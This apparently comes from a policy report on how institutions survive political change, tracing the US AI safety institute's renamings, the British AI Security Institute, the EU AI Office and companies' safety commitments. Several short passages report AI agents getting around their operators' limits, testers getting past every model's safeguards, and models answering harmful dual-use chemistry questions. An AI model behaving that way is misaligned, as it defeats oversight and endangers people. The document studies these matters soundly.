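### Making a decision hard to reverse

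Whether a presidential order remains in force is a poor guide to whether it still matters. Lowande and Poznansky looked for orders whose results a successor would struggle to undo, such as selling land, moving equipment or releasing secrets. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. The gap is modest, and the researchers inferred each order's effects from its text without checking what had happened.

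Their case studies show the mechanism more clearly. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, that the Pentagon had given to local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the police had returned the equipment and the Pentagon had scrapped much of it. In Michigan, a National Guard facility had blown up the old vehicles in target practice. Trump got the credit for reversing Obama's policy, but the distribution of equipment barely changed.

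Revoking Biden's AI order couldn't take back information that companies had already supplied, but it could stop officials from asking for more.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) similarly argues that after a law is reformed, the people who benefited from the old rules can still fight to restore them. A reform therefore lasts when it breaks up their power or gives others a reason to defend the new rules. The 1978 law deregulating airlines did both. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and removed many special tax breaks, but it left Congress free to grant new ones, which Congress soon did as lobbyists kept asking for them.

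### What protects an institution

A statute forces an agency's opponents to win votes in both chambers of Congress to abolish it, and it gives the agency allies on the committees that oversee it. Lewis's estimate may somewhat overstate how much statutes help, because Congress is more likely to legislate for bodies that already have broad support. A statute also doesn't guarantee that an agency will keep its staff. In 2025 officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, the national service agency, on leave. According to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*, they also ordered an end to almost half its grants.

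In Lewis's data, neither having a line in the federal budget nor the size of the budget made a clear difference to whether an institution survived. Supporters can campaign for a definite sum when an institution has its own line, but opponents can also target that line for deletion. Money from outside the annual budget probably protects an institution better. Between 1989 and 2012, financial autonomy gave some protection to British executive agencies, which deliver services at arm's length from ministries.

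Beneficiaries who know what they would lose can protect a programme for decades. Social Security, for example, has tens of millions of beneficiaries. *Persistent unilateral action* presents a formal model in which even an executive action can last if it strengthens the groups that want it, because they can then wear down the opposition. But this kind of support takes time to build, and a body that exists to prevent disasters has trouble building it because people can't identify the disasters they were spared.

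In Britain, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and missing performance targets did not increase an agency's risk of closure. This suggests that technical usefulness may not persuade a new government to keep experts it didn't choose. Expert advice can also provoke opposition. The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and angered Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi that touched on race. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and moved its work to two other agencies. An institution may last longer if it can change what it offers. Among Roosevelt's New Deal agencies, the ability to adapt seems to have mattered as much as clever design.

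Congress can also insulate an agency from the president, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) found that such agencies last longer. This protection depends on presidents respecting the rules or courts enforcing them. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions despite laws that allowed removal only for cause. Insulation from the president also does not protect an agency from Congress, which abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the oldest independent regulator, in 1995.

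Low visibility helps an agency survive because politicians have to notice it before they can close it. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is worth keeping. The risk of closure therefore rises at first, peaks about five years after the agency's creation, and then falls. In Britain, media attention made ministers more likely to close their predecessors' agencies.

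An obscure body has few people to defend it when someone looks for things to cut. In a January 2024 article, Lowande and Poznansky gave the Office of Environmental Justice, inside the Environmental Protection Agency, as an example of executive action that lasts. It was still running then, although Bush and Trump had both opposed its work. A year later, Trump revoked Clinton's order on environmental justice, and the agency then began closing its environmental justice offices.

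### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had several of these protections. Congress created it by statute in 1972, when members were voting on supersonic aircraft and missile defence and relied heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. The president had no control over the office. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, with equal numbers from each party, and they appointed its director for a six-year term.

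The OTA could not regulate anything or tell Congress how to vote. Its staff convened outside experts and interested groups, then published reports that set out the options and their likely consequences. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million a year and had produced roughly 750 reports and papers.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complained that its reports often took more than a year, too long for many decisions, and that other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives had distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. But the immediate cause of its closure was the election of November 1994. Republicans won both chambers after promising to shrink government, and their leaders wanted to show they would start with Congress itself. The OTA was a convenient example because it was small enough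 to abolish completely.

The Office of Technology Assessment had defenders in both parties. In the House, the Republican Amo Houghton and George Brown, the senior Democrat on the science committee, led the effort to save it. In the Senate, the Democrats Ernest Hollings and Edward Kennedy argued for it, and the Republican Orrin Hatch, who had served on its board, also supported it. The House voted in the summer of 1995 to keep a smaller version, using money from the Library of Congress. The Senate rejected a similar proposal, and the final budget included only enough money to close the office, which shut at the end of September.

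Houghton and his allies needed a majority every year to keep the office open, and a single year without funding was enough to close it. The statute did not protect against this. Committee members and their staff valued the reports most, but they were a minority in Congress, and no large group of voters would have noticed the loss. The balanced board had kept the office's work from becoming partisan, but it also meant that neither party regarded the office as its own. Lewis found that divided government generally protects agencies, but in 1995 the Democratic president had little reason to fight a Republican Congress over its own staff.

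The case also shows that people can disagree about whether an institution is useful. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was enthusiastic about science and thought members could consult scientists themselves. But Congress lost people who could weigh competing expert claims for it. By 2023 senators were relying partly on fellows funded by foundations and companies.

### A surviving name and a surviving function

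Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, so the OTA still exists in law, though it has no staff, and could reopen if Congress funded it. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some of the OTA's former work. It began its own technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

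Libgober asks whether an agency has really ceased to exist if its former staff do the same work under a new legal body. In his count of agency deaths, Lewis left out simple name changes and transfers of whole agencies to larger ones, but included agencies that had changed their name, location and function, even if their staff and some of their work continued. Some of the deaths he counted are therefore closer to mergers. When Congress ended the National Biological Service, most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, another science agency that Republicans targeted at the same time, by contrast lost its staff and most of its functions.

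An agency may also keep its name and offices while a new government changes its purpose. Lewis acknowledges that his death rate would be higher if he counted agencies whose missions had changed this much as dead. Sometimes the work continues after its original purpose has gone, as when family planning services continued after officials lost enthusiasm for slowing population growth. Whether that counts as survival depends on whether a movement wanted the service itself or the original purpose.

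Moving a function can weaken it even if its staff move with it. Lewis points out that where an agency sits in government, and how many political appointees run it, affects how much influence politicians have over its work. A testing team would have less freedom to publish bad news if it were moved from an independent board to a minister who wanted good news.

Movements also leave behind more than agencies. David Meyer and Eulalie Laschever, in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America* (2016), describe how American movements leave people, ideas, laws and bureaucracies in the political system after mobilisation declines. Political scientists can count closed agencies and revoked orders fairly easily, but it is much harder to measure what happens when a former official takes a job elsewhere or a new agency adopts an old testing method. A study that counted only agencies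 would miss this kind of survival, although an idea without a budget or authority may not achieve much.

### A checklist for any institution

- **Legal basis:** Who can end it, and does that take a signature, a new regulation or a vote in the legislature?
- **Money:** Does it need new money every year, and who can block that without abolishing it?
- **Defenders:** Who would notice its closure within a few months, and do they have votes, money or a seat on the right committee?
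- **Usefulness:** What does it do for a minister or president who dislikes the people who founded it?
- **Independence:** Who can dismiss its head or its staff, and would a court stop them?
- **Visibility:** Has a politician promised to abolish it, or is it closely associated with one party?
- **Reversibility:** What has it already done that a successor could not undo?
- **Function:** Does it still do the same work, with the same powers and freedom to publish, whatever its name is now?

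## What became of the AI safety institutes?

The American AI Safety Institute had a budget of about $10 million a year, and Trump had campaigned against its founders' AI policy. No statute established it, so his officials could have closed it without asking Congress. Instead, they kept it, renamed it twice and gave it different work. The British institute changed one word of its name and continued much as before.

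### A new name and a new mission

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, left in February 2025, and the American delegation to that month's Paris summit included nobody from the institute. NIST was also preparing to dismiss probationary employees, which threatened the institute because it had only begun hiring a year earlier. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), people expected the institute to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration.

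On 3 June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would stay inside NIST and act as the AI industry's main contact in government.

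Much of the testing role survived. Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. But he wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He didn't mention loss of control, the danger that worries many AI safety advocates most and is hardest to demonstrate in advance.

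He also added work that had little to do with safety. The centre was to assess how American systems compared with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Advocates had welcomed the body as a first step towards oversight, but it was now also instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

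### More companies, more tests

The centre's testing grew for almost a year after that. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in 2024 and since renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

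These agreements give the centre fairly deep access. Developers often hand over versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model can do, not just what it will refuse to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. The centre had formal access to more companies under Trump than under Biden. But the agreements are voluntary, and a company that dislikes the results doesn't have to change anything.

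The centre also published some of its findings. It released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models suited an administration that saw AI as a race with China, and it gained the centre at least one useful supporter in the Senate.

### The trouble of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November NIST's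 director, Arvind Raman, was still running the centre as well as NIST.

The bigger change came in June, when administration officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Officials described the halt as a pause while they carried out Trump's new executive order on AI security. That order gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to set a classified standard for the most capable models and decide which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Some officials told the Journal that the order had assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing.

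Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he asked them to let the centre keep working and, as far as possible, publish its findings. He argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the centre's work on flaws in DeepSeek's models. His letter suggests that the centre's new work on China had given Republicans a reason to defend it. The letter doesn't seem to have changed the policy, because the reports had still not resumed in November.

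The two officials Budd wrote to were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. According to the Journal, Cairncross had helped give the order to stop publishing. In October The Information reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the White House now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under them. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

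By then the centre had been renamed a second time. Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike Lutnick's renaming, this one came from a rule for the whole executive branch, and we can infer little from it about the centre's mission.

According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, has lost staff, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. AP calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the White House had already removed one director and helped suppress the centre's reports.

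AP and The Information both report that control was moving to the White House. Anonymous former officials may have grievances, but The Information's source was a White House official who supported the change. The two accounts differ mainly over what the move would do. Some critics in AP's report fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

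Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. Transformer thought the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress because of a clause that would let federal law displace state AI laws.

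Money alone wouldn't have given the centre influence. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had apparently tested the model concerned days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer found that the decision came out of a contest among people close to Trump, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks. The test results seem to have mattered little. Transformer has some reason to want a stronger centre, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many AI safety advocates. But Gizmodo, drawing on different reporting, also describes the White House and Treasury taking control over testing from the centre.

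### What the centre still does

In autumn 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. It tests how much a model helps with questions that could have a peaceful or a harmful purpose. Most earlier tests used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise and refuse.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. More worryingly, models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results don't show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help, since answering test questions correctly is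 very different from succeeding in a laboratory.

Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's term, but the idea came from conversations held when the institute was new. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the project, DualChem, continued through two changes of the institute's name. Scale itself ran the models through the test and announced the scores. The company sells testing services to governments, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any field officials wanted.

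In October the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models. They cover cases in which an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something nobody asked for and gets around its operators' limits. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, they range from preparing for and detecting an incident to recovering from it and reporting it to the government. They include confirming that the problem has been contained before a company lets its agents resume work.

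All ten are voluntary, but they deal with a form of loss of control, a subject Lutnick had left out of the centre's tasks sixteen months earlier. NIST presented them as progress on a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan, and it is preparing more guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency's plans include adapting its main guide on computer security incidents to AI, after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

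The centre still publishes advice to companies, but it has stopped publishing its findings about particular companies' models. A legislator or customer would need those findings to judge whether the companies had followed the advice.

### Britain changes one word

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and producing child abuse images. The government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic the same day.

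Many people saw the change as a gesture towards Washington, and the reference to free speech does sound like one. The change did very little harm to AI safety advocates. Social harms had been one of the institute's four original priorities, and Kyle cut back some of that work while research on loss of control continued. In July 2025 the institute launched an international fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The change most hurt those who had complained in 2023 that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from discrimination and other present harms.

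The British institute is also much larger than the American centre. Transformer says it has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one because it counts only the $10 million from Congress, while Transformer includes the loan. Both figures imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

British testers work under voluntary agreements too, with several of the same companies, but they have more public results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published when they released GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. This comparison may be a bit unfair to the Americans, because they can share findings privately or test in classified settings, and the companies decide what to publish. The British institute also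 publishes its own reports. In December 2025 it summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models and said its researchers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

### Why did the British institute fare better?

The British institute still has no statutory basis and is part of the technology ministry. It is formally no more independent than the American centre, so the law does not explain why the two fared differently.

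The simplest explanation for the British institute's survival is that nobody with power in Britain wanted to undo it. Labour had no reason to treat Sunak's institute as an opponent's project, whereas Trump's officials associated the American one with Biden. Political opportunity theory predicts this contrast reasonably well.

A large and fairly secure budget also helped, because it let the institute recruit researchers who might otherwise have joined a company. Once it had them, it became useful to other parts of government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Officials who have no interest in the advocates' wider views still have reason to want the institute's tests.

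The American centre has skilled people too. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But British officials seem to have brought their experts into decisions, while the White House relied on other advisers when deciding what to do about Mythos.

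Britain may also value its institute more than the United States values its own because Britain has less power over AI companies. The United States can restrict a model's export or threaten to cancel a company's contracts. Britain has few such powers over American developers, but those developers want the institute's findings, which gives British ministers a way to join discussions with them. A future government could still decide to spend the money on data centres instead. Unlike its American counterpart in January 2025, the institute has not yet faced an incoming government hostile to AI safety.

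### The network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Its members came from nine countries and the European Union. They planned to agree on how to test advanced models and to compare their results. By July 2025, they had run three joint exercises, the last on AI agents.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name fits the members' main work, which had been comparing test methods. But Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had announced the network as part of a strategy on AI safety, and agreeing on how to measure a risk does not commit governments to reducing it.

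The narrower purpose probably helped to keep the United States in the network. Lutnick had told his centre to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, so it would have had difficulty belonging to a group working towards common rules, but it could easily join one that studied test methods. The narrower purpose also meant that the network no longer had much to do with deciding which models were safe enough to release.

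### A law that companies must obey

The European Union chose legislation, which Washington and London avoided. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

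Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the American centre nor the British institute can compel a company to do any of this.

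The Act also shows how a statute can be weakened. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, were due to take effect on the same day. Companies and several governments complained that the technical standards weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the law granting it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Most of the rules now take effect in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028.

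Opponents of the high-risk rules had to persuade the Commission, a majority of the European Parliament and most member governments, and they won only a delay. Trump removed the reporting duty in Biden's order entirely with one signature. The duties on frontier models, which matter most to AI safety advocates, took effect roughly on time, but people worried about discrimination in hiring will have to wait for the high-risk rules. But by November 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only three months, and using them against an American company would risk a trade dispute with Trump, who has threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies.

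| | American centre | British institute | International network | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Lost "Safety" in 2025 and "AI" in 2026 | "Safety" became "Security" in 2025 | Lost "Safety" in 2025 | Unchanged |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Members pay for their own work | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than three times the American number | Members' staff, coordinated by Britain | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work on AI |
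| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary agreements | Only through its members | Can require access by law |
| Publication | Guidance continues; model assessments stopped in June 2026 | Publishes test results and research | Publishes joint work on test methods | Publishes guidance; enforcement has barely begun |
| Independence | Officials report informally to the White House | Part of a ministry, with no statute | Depends on each government | Part of the Commission, with powers set by statute |

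### Did the American institute survive?

One can read the American institute's history as a successful adaptation. The institute dropped the word "safety", took on work about China and became useful to officials who disliked its founders. In return, it kept much of its expertise and gained access to three more companies. By October 2026 it was advising developers on what to do when an AI agent escapes its limits, which is close to what advocates had originally wanted from it. OpenAI and a Republican senator were asking the government to support it. If Lutnick had closed it in 2025, the government would have had to build a new team just as the models became more dangerous.

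Advocates wanted a public body that could find out whether a model was dangerous and tell people who could act. By that standard, the centre's record seems less flattering. It still looks for dangers, but it can't tell the public what it finds, and the officials who decide what happens to a model can ignore it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret. In the same story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were also being encouraged to test themselves or hire their own evaluators.

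Secrecy is more justified here than Toh allows. A detailed report on how a model helps someone make a chemical weapon would be dangerous to publish, and many AI safety advocates would agree. But the centre could leave out the methods and still say whether a model had passed, as the British institute often does.

The first version fits the evidence better until June 2026, and the second fits better afterwards. The centre survived the period when the White House seemed least interested in AI safety, and lost much of its freedom once senior officials began to worry about what the models could do. Under political opportunity theory, one would expect growing official concern to strengthen the experts who shared it. Instead, that concern brought in the NSA, the Treasury and the White House, all of which had more power than a small office in NIST. Because no statute governs what the centre publishes,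 the White House could block its reports with an instruction, and a later administration could allow them again in the same way.

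## Did companies and funders keep their commitments?

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he did not revoke the companies' own promises. But a company can let a promise lapse without telling anyone, and a change of government may give it more reason to. Keeping a safety promise takes time and money, and a company will do it more readily if officials check on it, if it expects a law to follow when promises fail, and if its rivals have promised the same. An election can quickly remove the officials and the threat of a law. Rivals' promises may last longer, but once one company abandons its promise, the others have less reason to keep theirs.

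### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that made the 2023 pledges, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

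The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the first six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points anyway.

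These results don't measure Trump's effect on the companies, because the evidence ends three weeks before he took office. The Biden administration obtained the companies' promises but never set up a way to check whether they were kept. Companies were failing to show that they had kept them while Biden was still in office.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements with the renamed institute in 2026, so compliance with this commitment probably improved under Trump.

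Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the pledges had changed what companies did. For example, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

### The Seoul commitments

The main Seoul promise was easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it would test for severe risks and respond to them. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

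By late 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM, Samsung and the other six as having broken their promise.

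The twelve companies included all the leading American developers. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several came out within days of Vance's speech in Paris. Companies therefore kept this promise after the US government had lost interest in it, which counts against the idea that keeping promises depends on a friendly government. But publishing a document takes little effort, anyone could see which companies had failed to do it, and the EU's AI Act was already law.

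The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

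The totals are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and older industries took decades to reach it. However, the companies also fell short on some of what they had promised in Seoul. They had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high, but most of the frameworks qualify this with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The median score on measures against loss of control was 6%.

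The frameworks also leave out most of the harms that worried the advocates' critics in 2023. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that most of the frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination, although Cohere came last in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to.

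Anthropic admitted some minor lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old policy would also have required it to protect its models from theft by foreign states at higher levels of capability, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. Previously, the company started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from a lower level and will add some of the stricter ones only if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead. In return, it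 promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

Anthropic (2026) blamed technical uncertainty, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the difficulty of acting alone. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. A long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

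Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gives more weight to flaws in the original design and says the poor prospects for regulation were not new. One flaw was that admitting a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or even a pause, which put pressure on the people assessing the risk. He also says he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

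In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, in a way that reporting too high a risk while carrying on will not. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. They note that others think the original pledge was firmer than Anthropic now suggests.

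Williams and Freund also complained that Anthropic would be assessing its own work. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. By July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, so the company can amend the new promises as easily as the old ones.

### Politics, competition or technical doubt?

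The best evidence that competition mattered most is an escape clause in Anthropic's old policy. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Trump's election was still three weeks away, and Biden's order was still in force.

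Technical doubt alone can't explain the change. A company unsure whether a model is dangerous could wait until it knows more, and waiting puts it at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals won't wait. But the doubt did make it harder for Anthropic to persuade anyone else to slow down.

Politics had a less direct effect. When Anthropic wrote the policy in 2023, it expected the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company, and hoped that governments would have recognised the danger by the time those safeguards were needed. So the pledge was partly a bet that the political opening would widen. A law binding every developer would have removed much of the fear of falling behind, but by 2026 Washington was very unlikely to pass one. Karnofsky plays down the role of politics, but he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started around the time Trump took office.

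The new policy is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. The company has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it could already do that before it made the promise.

Google DeepMind moved in the same direction with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third versions of its framework. The second version set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–24 rate as an example. The third refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

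Elon Musk's company xAI also loosened its framework between February and August 2025. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, though they caution that a company's internal practice may be better or worse than its published policy.

These cases make it less likely that Anthropic's reasons were unique to it. All of these changes came after Trump took office, so they don't show whether competition or politics was the cause, and only the earlier escape clause helps separate the two.

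California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. The risk of a fine, however, gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Did the money and people stay?

The advocates' donors had made commitments too, by paying for think tanks and fellowships in Washington. If they paid mainly for access, they might have stopped once the advocates lost access to the White House. No public data series seems to track philanthropic spending on AI policy, or the number of AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies, across the years before and after January 2025. Without one, published figures can't show how much money or how many people left, stayed or moved elsewhere.

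The figures that are public, such as those for Open Philanthropy's grants to Horizon and RAND, mostly come from before the change. Even a full list of later grants would be hard to compare with these, because grants often last several years and can cover subjects besides AI.

There is little other evidence. Stephen McAleese counted about 500 people in roughly 45 organisations working on the non-technical side of AI safety in 2025, but a single count can't show a trend. The Center for AI Policy, which had campaigned for the American institute's budget, couldn't get the funding it needed. Donors may have been giving up on advocacy in Washington, or they may only have preferred other groups.

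Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But most of this research is technical, so it is a poor indicator of how many people were talking to congressional staff.

A few careers are easier to follow. Ben Buchanan left the White House when Biden's term ended, Paul Christiano stayed at the American testing centre, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. But we can't infer from these three what happened to hundreds of less prominent people.

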